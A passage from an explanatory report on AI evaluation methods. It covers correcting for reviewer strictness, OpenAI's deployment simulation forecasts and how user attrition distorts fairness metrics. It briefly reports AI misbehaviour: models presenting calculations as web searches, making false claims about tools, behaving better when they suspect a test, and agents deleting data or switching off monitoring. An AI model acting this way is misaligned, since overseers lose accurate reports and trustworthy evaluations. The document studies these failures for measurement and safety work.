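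The correction is simple if both graders worked in the same round on similar cases. B's pass rate is 20 points below A's, so the evaluator multiplies 20 points by the share of cases B graded and adds the result to the round's pass rate. The first round becomes 86 + 0.20 × 20 = 90%, and the second becomes 78 + 0.60 × 20 = 90%. Both rates are now on A's scale, so they can be compared, although nobody has established that A's standard is the right one.

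### An interview agent with three reviewers

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) applied a correction of this kind to Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Their nine-part checklist included delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. The overall index was the average of the nine parts.

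Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until May 21, when Reviewer B joined and scored about half of each batch from then on. A third reviewer scored part of only one batch. On the same batches, B's index was 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between individual interviews. The batch a recording came from explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

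The statistical model treats each score as a sum:

$$y_{irt}=\theta_t+\gamma_r+\varepsilon_{irt}.$$

Here $y_{irt}$ is reviewer $r$'s score for interview $i$ in batch $t$, $\theta_t$ is the agent's performance in that batch, $\gamma_r$ is how generous or strict the reviewer is, and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ covers everything particular to the interview. Zhang and Esposito set A's value of $\gamma$ to zero. They then estimate B's value from the batches that A and B shared, and subtract it from B's scores to put every score on A's scale.

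Each batch estimate still contains sampling noise, so a second step smooths the series. It assumes that performance drifts by a random amount each week, estimates the typical size of that drift from the data, and pulls each batch's estimate towards those of its neighbours. Less certain estimates move further.

Between May 9 and August 10, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, while the adjusted score rose by 0.48. In the last of these batches, B scored 112 recordings and A scored 148, so B's 43% share lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. From March to August, the smoothed index rose by 0.53, while the raw monthly trend was almost zero.

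The scores from A alone are a good check because they need no correction for the reviewer. They rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, slightly more than the 0.102 for the adjusted scores of all reviewers. Support tickets, which do not depend on the reviewers, also suggest improvement. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. Tickets are an imperfect measure of failures because only some applicants complain.

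Zhang and Esposito estimated the reviewers' differences separately for each part of the checklist, because one correction would not have suited every part. B was much stricter than A about delays, by 1.40 standard deviations, but the two agreed about whether the video had frozen. Deciding whether a pause is too long takes more judgement than recognising a frozen video. B was more lenient than A about "critical failures", such as a lost connection or badly mismatched sound and picture, and flagged fewer of them.

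### Fixed reference items

The correction assumes that reviewers get equally difficult interviews within a batch and that each reviewer's strictness stays constant. The second assumption was only roughly true. Reviewer B gave lower scores than reviewer A in all nine batches they shared, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would explain. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient by the same amount, the gap would not have changed, and the agent would have appeared to improve.

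To detect such a shift, the evaluator can keep a fixed set of old recordings as a reference and have the reviewers score them again in every round. Since the recordings do not change, any change in their scores must come from the grading. Suppose reviewers pass 40 of 50 reference recordings in March and 44 in August. That is a rise from 80% to 88%, so the same rise on new recordings would be no evidence that the agent had improved. But a difference of four recordings out of 50 could easily be chance, so the evaluator would want more recordings or several rounds before making a correction.

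The reference set should cover each part of the checklist and include many borderline cases, because items that every reviewer passes don't help measure how strict reviewers are. Reviewers may remember a recording and repeat their earlier verdict. Mixing unlabeled reference items in with new ones and replacing a few each round reduces this problem. The replacements need to overlap with the old items for at least one round so that results can still be compared between rounds.

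A model that grades answers needs the same check. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each new version of a model grader as a new reviewer. Unlike a person, a model grader can regrade thousands of old answers in a few hours.

The Youth AI Safety Institute will face this problem soon, because it plans to turn its human experts' assessments into repeatable, automated tests. If the experts and the automated grader both score one full round, the Institute can measure how their scores differ before it relies on the automated ones. It can also check its ChatGPT results without any new testing, by giving reviewers the stored answers from July and September in random order with the dates removed.

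Fixed prompts and fixed reference items have different uses:

| What the evaluator repeats | What can change the score | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts, with new answers from the model | The model or the grading | New kinds of use |
| The same old answers, graded again | The grading | Any change in the model or its users |
| New cases from current use | The model, its users or the grading | Which of the three changed |

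A team that wants to know both whether the model has changed and whether it still serves its current users needs all three.

### Changes between recorded releases

Because the interview study used new cases from current use, it could detect changes that a test after each release would have missed, but those changes were hard to explain. The firm released three changes to Zara that could affect its behaviour, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of May 21 and June 1, about seven weeks after the April release.

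Zhang and Esposito offer three possible explanations. Someone may have changed a setting that the firm's release records do not cover. The company that supplies the underlying model may have updated it without changing its name. Or the applicants may have changed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The share of applicants who came through a referral fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's.

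The recordings include no information about the applicant, the job or the internet connection, so the study cannot separate changes in the mix of interviews from changes within each group. It also cannot give an error rate for any user group. If Zara interrupted applicants with a particular accent more often, the index could still rise, and those applicants could lose a job because of a failed interview. The firm could have made these comparisons possible by storing a few details with each recording, though asking applicants for sensitive traits would raise privacy problems.

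The study also estimates how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. If performance drifts at random, with a typical weekly change of 0.086 standard deviations, the variance of the estimate grows by 0.086² each week. Starting from a variance of about 0.003 after the last batch, the uncertainty five weeks later is

$$\sqrt{0.003+5\times 0.086^2}\approx 0.20.$$

That equals the change around the April release, the largest of the three. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer rule out a change of that size. This estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks, and it depends heavily on the late-May jump. Without that jump, the data show no clear drift in the index between releases. Other firms could use the method, but they would need their own data to choose an interval.

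Critical failures became more common around the April release even though the overall index improved, so a team that looked only at the index would have concluded that the release was a success. These failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Some may have been faults in the recording system, since applicants who reconnected could overwrite the first part of their recording.

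The checklist itself missed another problem. The firm also had reviewers score 910 recordings from versions it was testing before release. On one test channel, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 by early summer, while the checklist scores barely changed. The reviewers had noticed something that none of the checklist's nine parts covered, as OpenAI's expert testers had with the sycophantic update. The fault never reached real applicants. The firm's change log contains no evaluation findings, so it is unclear whether the reviewers' scores or the engineers' own tests led to the repair.

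## Testing a new model on recent conversations before release

A company that already runs a chatbot can test a new model before release by having it answer conversations from the past few weeks and counting the failures. This is the best reply to the claim that testing before release must go out of date, because the cases come from current users. OpenAI published its version of the idea, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. The simulation correctly predicted some large changes in ChatGPT's behaviour but missed a rise in replies that encourage emotional dependence.

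### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removes identifying details. In each conversation, the researchers pick one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
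2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has recorded before.
4. A grader model checks every reply for each known kind of failure. The fraction that fail is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

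Suppose a user has written five messages about neighbours who send coded signals. The researchers keep those messages and the older model's first four replies, but replace its fifth reply with one from the new model. The grader then judges whether the new reply reinforces the delusion.

A random sample of conversations can expose failures that test designers would not have thought of. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". They later simulated GPT-5.1's release on older conversations and concluded that their audit would have found the behaviour before users encountered it. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

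The method can also help catch failures that an update causes. A simulation could have exposed the flattery caused by the April 2025 update before its release, if a grader or the audit had checked for it.

Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled almost all of the traditional test cases as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

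### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

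The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much worse, as a selection from GPT-5.4 shows:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
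| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. But calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast, and failures on emotional reliance were three times as common. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the simulation for all three categories that concern people in distress (mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm).

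Assuming no change is hard to beat, because many failure rates barely change between models. The simulation's forecast was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so they can't use this pattern to decide which forecasts to trust. But developers most need to know about sudden rises, which the old model's rate can never predict.

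Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests on deliberately difficult conversations. Over three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult conversations predicted 7. Three of the difficult conversations' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the tests showed no change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation predicted 9 of 10 changes correctly and the difficult conversations predicted 7.

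The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, which they say was just before the release. They then improved the simulation while people were already using GPT-5.4, and registered revised forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. In the first set, the simulation's advantage over the difficult conversations could easily have been chance (P = 0.13). The P-value was 0.006 for the revised set, and 0.047 after the team corrected an error in the rival forecasts. The evidence from forecasts made before release is therefore weaker than the headline results.

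The revision did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at the release, implied about 47 violations of the harassment policy in 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the actual rate of 63.4 in real use.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can miss because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce how the model behaves in the real product. Let $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ be how often users brought conversation $x$ to the old model, $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ how often they bring it to the new one, and $r(x)$ the new model's chance of failing on it. Even a perfect simulation will miss the real rate by

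$$\sum_x \big[p_{\text{new}}(x)-p_{\text{old}}(x)\big]\,r(x).$$

A simulation can also get $r(x)$ wrong if the model runs with slightly different software, or if a web search returns different results than it would have at the time.

To separate the two sources of error, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered real conversations that people had had with it. Because these conversations came from the model's actual use, any remaining difference from that use had to come from the simulation itself. They found that the simulation was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

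This result supports testing before release, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But it comes from one release, and users had little time to change because the sampled GPT-5.2 conversations ended in January and the GPT-5.4 ones began in March. A factor of 2.5 is also a large error to build up in a few months, even if only one category in 20 reached it.

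The researchers also tracked failure rates week by week while each earlier model was in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, though the biggest changes tended to come with new models. OpenAI also adjusted ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users were not the only possible cause of the week-to-week variation. Still, a forecast that is right in the first week can be wrong a month later even without a new model, and only measurement after release would show the error. The variation is also a reason to sample the most recent conversations available.

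Much older conversations give worse forecasts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. In the main study, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would do worse 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

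WildChat did worst on failures related to long tasks that use tools, which are rare in its mostly short conversations. The data's age may not explain all of the lost accuracy, because people who volunteer their conversations for publication probably differ from other users. The result is still useful to outside evaluators, who could run a rough version of the test without OpenAI's private data.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

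OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company forecast the behavior of the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol by having it answer conversations from GPT-5.5. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns (a turn is one message and its reply) would violate its harassment policy.

To predict changes, OpenAI compared this simulation with one in which GPT-5.5 answered the same kind of conversations. Comparing two simulations is better than comparing one with real use, because distortions that affect both largely cancel out. Only two of the predicted changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

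OpenAI considered the rise in sexual content too small to change its view of the model's risk. The rise would mean about 200,000 more violations per billion replies. Both changes could also be partly due to chance. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories, so with ten categories and no real changes, about one could appear significant by chance.

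The mental health forecast is 20 disallowed replies per 100,000. That is four times the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, and even twice OpenAI's 2025 estimate of the share of messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures probably count different things, which makes these rates hard to compare between reports.

OpenAI reports a median simulation error of a factor of 1.2 for this version of the method. The figure comes from comparing a simulation of GPT-5.5 with real use of GPT-5.5 on conversations from the same period. It therefore measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces ChatGPT, but not the effect of changes in what users ask the next model. The earlier figure of 1.5 includes that effect, so the lower figure does not show that forecasts have improved.

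Nobody could check the previous forecasts, for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that the real rates were no longer comparable. This is a serious gap, since a forecast's main advantage over an ordinary test score is that later events can prove it wrong. OpenAI could avoid this by running the old measurement once more on real conversations before switching to a new one.

OpenAI published no such forecast for the August update. Its simulated tests and its trials with real users gave conflicting results on self-harm, and replaying recent conversations would have been a natural third check. GPT-5.4 had 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies, so a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 7. If the rate tripled, as it did in the simulated tests, the sample would contain about 22, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

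For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI published simulations that replayed tasks its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval or switching off monitoring. For ordinary chat safety, OpenAI's report gives scores on difficult conversations but does not forecast how often failures will occur.

| Model simulated | Tasks | Serious flags | Serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks |
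|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 | 66 |

A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because each step depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the responses of those files and services, using a reconstructed copy of the original workspace. In an earlier experiment, a judge model saw one real and one simulated run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without aids like this copy and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

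For GPT-6 Astra, the judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, so the imitation was less convincing. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to being tested. But when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement.

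These results are some evidence that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor for OpenAI's engineers. They are little help in judging whether the model serves different groups of the public equally well, and OpenAI warns that internal use differs from external use.

### People and conversations that the sample leaves out

A simulation can use only conversations that people have already had. If a company launches its chatbot in a new country, or adds a feature that attracts new users, the old sample contains none of the new users' conversations, however large it is. A growing group that is already in the sample is easier to handle, provided the developer makes a separate forecast for each group. OpenAI's published forecasts give only one rate for all users.

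Existing users also treat a new model differently. They may trust it with harder tasks, or write back differently because its replies are warmer. The simulation covers only one reply, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose the older model had gently questioned the user's belief about the neighbours in each of its first four replies. The new model would then continue a calmer conversation than it might have produced itself, so its fifth reply may look safer than it would in real use. In a preliminary experiment, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

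Some current users are missing too. The researchers left out:

- people who do not allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, a mode that people may well choose for sensitive subjects
- business accounts and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models
- conversations with file attachments.

The GPT-5.6 forecasts also exclude conversations that involve media other than text, so the sample would largely omit, for example, a blind person who sends photographs of letters to have them read aloud.

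The comparison with real use cannot show the effect of these exclusions, because the researchers filtered the real conversations in the same way. Similarly, if the grader misses harmful replies in Hindi, it misses them both in the simulation and after release, so the forecast still looks accurate. The reported accuracy therefore measures how well the simulation predicts what the grader will find among the included users, which may differ from the harm that all users experience.

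False flags also matter when the failure is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 20,000 adds 5 false violations per 100,000 replies, more than half of the 8.6 forecast for harassment.

### Rare failures in a small group

Suppose speakers of one language account for 1% of turns, and a model gives them a harmful reply in 20 of every 100,000 turns, the rate forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health. A random sample of a million turns contains about 10,000 from this group, and therefore

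$$10{,}000\times\frac{20}{100{,}000}=2\ \text{failures}.$$

If a sample is expected to contain two failures, the chance that it contains none is about $e^{-2}$, or 14%. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations for each model before GPT-5.4. At the same failure rate, a sample of one turn from each conversation would contain 0.4 failures on average, and about two in three such samples would contain none.

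Suppose a new model triples the group's failure rate, so the expected number of failures in a million turns rises from 2 to 6. If a developer finds those numbers in simulations of the old and new models, the P-value is about 0.29, too high to meet even OpenAI's lenient threshold. The increase would also be hard to detect in the overall rate. If everyone else also has 20 failures in 100,000 turns, the total rises from 200 to 204, while chance alone typically moves it by about 14.

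The group's original failures make up one in 500,000 turns. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

New kinds of failure have to be more common still to be detected in the audit. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed they would notice any new failure that appeared at least ten times. Because counts vary by chance, a failure is nearly certain to appear that often only if its expected count is about 20, or about 3 in 100,000 turns. They found no new failure that common. But a failure confined to a group that accounts for 1% of turns would reach that rate only if it affected about one in 350 of the group's turns.

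A developer can do much better by sampling more conversations from the group. Half a million turns in that language would contain about 100 failures at the old rate and 300 at the new one, a difference that is easy to detect. To calculate the overall rate, the developer would then give the group's result a weight of 1%. Sampling this way works well for language, which is visible in the text, but less well for age and sex.

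Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare but severe failures. The developer samples risky conversations more often and then corrects for the oversampling. If a conversation with signs of mania is 50 times as likely as others to enter the sample, each failure in it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. This requires the developer to recognise risky conversations beforehand. If the selection software misses how speakers of one language describe mania, their conversations with signs of mania enter the sample at the ordinary rate, and the sample will contain almost none of those failures.

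## When a badly served group stops using the system

A company that tests a model on recent conversations gets data only from people who still use the product. If a speech recogniser keeps making errors for people with a certain accent, some of them will stop using it, and next month's data will contain fewer of those errors. The average error rate can then fall even though the model works no better for anyone. This mainly affects products that people choose to use, unlike a hospital's risk model, which patients can rarely opt out of.

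*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this process mathematically and studies what happens when a developer also retrains the model on the remaining users. Most later work is also theoretical, and there is still little direct evidence that people leave AI products because of errors specific to their group.

### How departures lower the average error

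In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, a group's users in the next period are the current users who stay, plus new arrivals:

$$N_g(t+1)=N_g(t)\,\nu\big(e_g(t)\big)+b_g.$$

Here $N_g(t)$ is the number of users in group $g$, $e_g(t)$ is the group's error rate and $b_g$ is the number of arrivals per period. The function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rate rises. In the simplest version, $\nu(e)=1-e$, so a group with a 10% error rate loses 10% of its users each period.

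Suppose a model that never changes serves two groups. Group A has 900 users, a 10% error rate, 90% retention and 90 new users per period. Group B has 100 users, a 40% error rate, 60% retention and 10 new users per period.

| Period | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 900 | 70 | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 900 | 52 | 5.5% | 11.6% |
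| 5 | 900 | 31 | 3.3% | 11.0% |
| Long run | 900 | 25 | 2.7% | 10.8% |

Group A stays at 900 because 90 people leave and 90 arrive each period. Group B loses 40 people in the first period and gains 10. It keeps shrinking until it reaches 25, when the 10 who leave each period match the 10 who arrive. The average error falls from 13% to 10.8% only because the mix of users changes.

In this version, a group settles at $b_g/e_g$ users. If each person uses the product once per period, the group produces $e_g\times b_g/e_g=b_g$ failures per period, whatever its error rate. If B's error rate were 80% instead of 40%, B would settle at 12 or 13 users and still produce 10 failures per period. The long-run average error rate would be 11.0% instead of 10.8%. At launch, the same difference would have raised the average from 13% to 17%.

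Reporting by group would reveal B's 40% error rate, at launch or later. But group figures can also mislead if some members fare much worse than others. Suppose half of B's users have a 10% error rate and the other half, who have a stronger accent, have a 70% error rate. Each half gains 5 new users per period. In the long run, B has 50 well-served users and only 7 of the others. B's error rate falls from 40% to 17.5% and its gap with A shrinks from 30 points to 7.5, which the developer would probably report as progress on fairness.

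Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, also suggest that a model may look fair today because the groups it failed have already left. They prove that if better-served groups grow at the expense of others and the model stays fixed, average accuracy can't end up lower than it started. Their population model has no steady flow of newcomers, so eventually only the best-served group remains. They caution that this result describes the distant future and doesn't show how fast a group would shrink.

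The same problem affects performative risk, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines as a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. In the example, the long-run performative risk is 10.8%. A developer who cared only about this number could reduce it to 10% by driving away the rest of group B.

### Why retraining can widen the gap

Developers usually retrain a model to minimise its average error on current data, so a group with fewer users has less influence on the result. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must give everyone the same number, $\theta$. Some users want 1 and the others want −1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the number they want. If a share $s$ of users want 1, the average loss is lowest at $\theta=2s-1$. The two groups' losses are then

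$$L_{1}=4(1-s)^2,\qquad L_{-1}=4s^2.$$

With equal groups, both losses are 1. If 55% of users want 1, their loss falls to 0.81 and the other group's rises to 1.21. Suppose the fraction of each group that stays is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the group's loss. The larger group then keeps 44% of its users and the smaller group keeps 30%. Near an even split, an imbalance grows by about 10% each round, even if equal numbers of newcomers join both groups.

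Such an imbalance grows when fitting the model better to one group makes it much worse for the other, and when users react strongly to errors. If users are more patient, or if one model can serve both groups well, newcomers can restore the balance.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that started out with similar, high accuracy for two equally large groups. One rule would have worked well for both. But chance differences in accuracy gradually shifted the classifier toward one group, and after 500 rounds of retraining the other had almost disappeared. A launch test would have missed this failure, even with separate results for each group, because it developed after release.

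A check soon after release can also come before a badly served group starts to leave. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommendation system with two groups of users. If the favoured group's share of the population exceeds a threshold, the other group gradually stops using the system. The threshold moves as use changes. In one simulation with groups of equal size, both groups' use grew at first. The threshold then fell from 53% to 49%, just below the favoured group's 50% share, and the other group began to leave.

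Losing a group can also hurt the people who stay. Saig and Rosenfeld trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and mirror images, treating them as two groups. Accuracy was 93.5% with an equal mix but 92.6% when only one group remained. The equal mix was unstable under ordinary retraining. They stabilised it by overcorrecting, so that if current users are split 60–40, the developer trains as if the split were 40–60.

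### Training for the worst plausible group

A developer who knew everyone's group could train the model to minimise the highest group error rate. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't know, and use a method called distributionally robust optimisation. The developer picks the smallest group share worth protecting, $\alpha$, and trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst plausible mix of users:

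$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)],\qquad r=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2.$$

Here $P$ is the current mix of cases, $Q$ is a reweighted version of it, $\ell$ is the loss on a case, and $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the two mixes differ. The limit $r$ is large enough that $Q$ can consist entirely of any one group whose share is at least $\alpha$. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of every such group, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on all their losses.

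The training procedure ignores cases with a loss below a threshold. For the rest, it squares the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold and minimises the average. With a threshold of 0.5, a case with a loss of 0.4 is ignored, a loss of 0.6 counts as 0.01, and a loss of 0.9 counts as 0.16, sixteen times as much.

No group's share falls below $\alpha$ if the worst-case loss stays low enough and newcomers include enough people from each group. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the loss condition is hard to verify in practice. In their simulated classification task, the method kept accuracy at about 80%, while the minority group's accuracy under ordinary training fell quickly after about 300 rounds in most runs.

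The method also gives extra weight to cases whose loss is high because their label is wrong or because someone is attacking the system. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the cases it emphasises may not match the groups that have historically suffered discrimination. The method also can't protect people who have already disappeared from the data.

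Equalising the wrong measure can fail as well. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, added common fairness rules to a similar model of retention. They found that a group can keep shrinking if the rule equalises something other than what makes people leave. For example, a developer might equalise false positive rates when users leave because of any kind of error. Developers need to know why people leave in order to choose the right rule, but they often lack that information.

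### The text-completion experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African American English and Standard American English. They trained one model in the ordinary way and one with the robust method on each of five mixes, in which African American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training data.

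They then recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one of the systems. Fifty workers tried each combination of system and dialect, giving 1,000 survey responses. Workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said yes or no when asked if they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The researchers counted a "yes" as staying with the system.

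A simulation used these answers to model how the two groups of users would change over time. For African American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell slightly. If the same number of new users joins each period, a group that keeps 85% of its users each period eventually becomes twice as large as one that keeps 70%.

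The experiment shows that a different training method can make people more willing to use a product, but it is weak evidence about real departures because nobody in it actually stopped using one. The researchers also assigned workers to a dialect, so someone retyping tweets in African American English may not have spoken it. A worker who finds an unfamiliar phrase tedious to type may react differently from a person whose phone keeps "correcting" their own speech. The satisfaction score measured how happy workers were with the whole task, including its slow on-screen keyboard.

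The group using African American English ended up more satisfied than the other group under the robust method. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss therefore didn't fully capture what people liked, which matters because users in the model leave in response to errors.

### Evidence from products in use

A convincing field study would follow people over time, record the errors they encounter and compare who leaves. The closest recent study, by Shashidhar and colleagues, analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service and defined leaving as 30 consecutive days without activity. Nearly half of users who mostly chose niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music.

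This fits the theory, but the groups differ in taste rather than age, sex, race or language. The study can't show that poor recommendations caused the difference, since niche listeners might have left for a service with a larger catalogue. The researchers also fitted their model to the service's data and simulated the future, and niche users left in the simulation too. But the simulation assumes that people leave when recommendations are bad, so it can't test whether they do.

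Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented US dialects in four places. When asked how they cope with speech recognition failures, 49.8% included "stop using technology" among their answers. The share was 80% in Tucson, where most participants were Native American, but that was only 20 of 25 people.

Liang and Wassink interpret these answers as complete abandonment, but all the participants also reported using voice technology regularly, so many may have meant that they give up on a particular task or device. The study has no comparison group of mainstream-dialect speakers, who sometimes give up too. Because it recruited regular users, the survey also missed people who had abandoned the technology for good, so it could understate the problem as well as overstate it.

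People who keep using the system may hide its failures by changing their behaviour. In the same survey, 82.8% said they repeat themselves, and 58.1% of the Atlanta participants said they change how they speak. *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, from Google, reports that Black users shift away from African American English so that voice products understand them. If the recogniser then makes fewer errors, it is because users changed their speech, but a test on their recordings would show this as an improvement in the model.

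Chatbot users may adapt in a similar way by switching languages. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024 and found that people used English disproportionately often in places where AI models handled the local languages poorly. An error rate for conversations in the local language would leave out people who had switched to English. The researchers also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations because they wanted to study repeat users, but this removes people who tried the chatbot a few times, found it useless in their language and left.

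Some people in a badly served group may never start using the system. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared countries whose main language has little text online with other countries. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in the first group used AI, compared with 21.3% in the second. Most of that gap reflected differences such as income and internet access. After adjusting for these, the paper estimated a shortfall of 2.1 percentage points. That is about a fifth of the actual level of use, with a plausible range of 4% to 38%. The data can't distinguish people who stopped using AI from people who never tried it.

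Some evidence suggests that poorly treated users don't always leave. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examines an online ride platform where minority drivers faced a disadvantage. The researchers checked old profiles for new reviews in December 2018 and found that minority drivers were more likely than others to remain active. New minority drivers were no more likely to leave than other new drivers. Although the disadvantage did not come from an AI model, the result is a warning against treating high retention as proof that a product serves people well. They may put up with bad treatment if they need the income or have no better option.

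Leaving can also benefit the person who leaves. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models groups that move between several services according to their error rates, while each service retrains on its current users. A group that leaves one service may find another that suits it better. The first service's average error would still fall, even if its model had not improved.

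### Measuring people who are no longer there

The simplest remedy is to follow everyone who joined at the same time. In the original example, 73% of A's launch users remain after three periods, but only 22% of B's. The developer can also keep scoring the early use of people who later left. Scoring only each new group's first period gives a steady average of 13%, because A and B always arrive in the same proportions.

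Following people this way requires knowing their group when they join, which isn't necessary for calculating the newcomers' average. Neither method shows why people left. OpenAI's finding that people try more kinds of task over time suggests that newcomers also differ from experienced users. If word spreads that a product fails a group, fewer people from that group will join.

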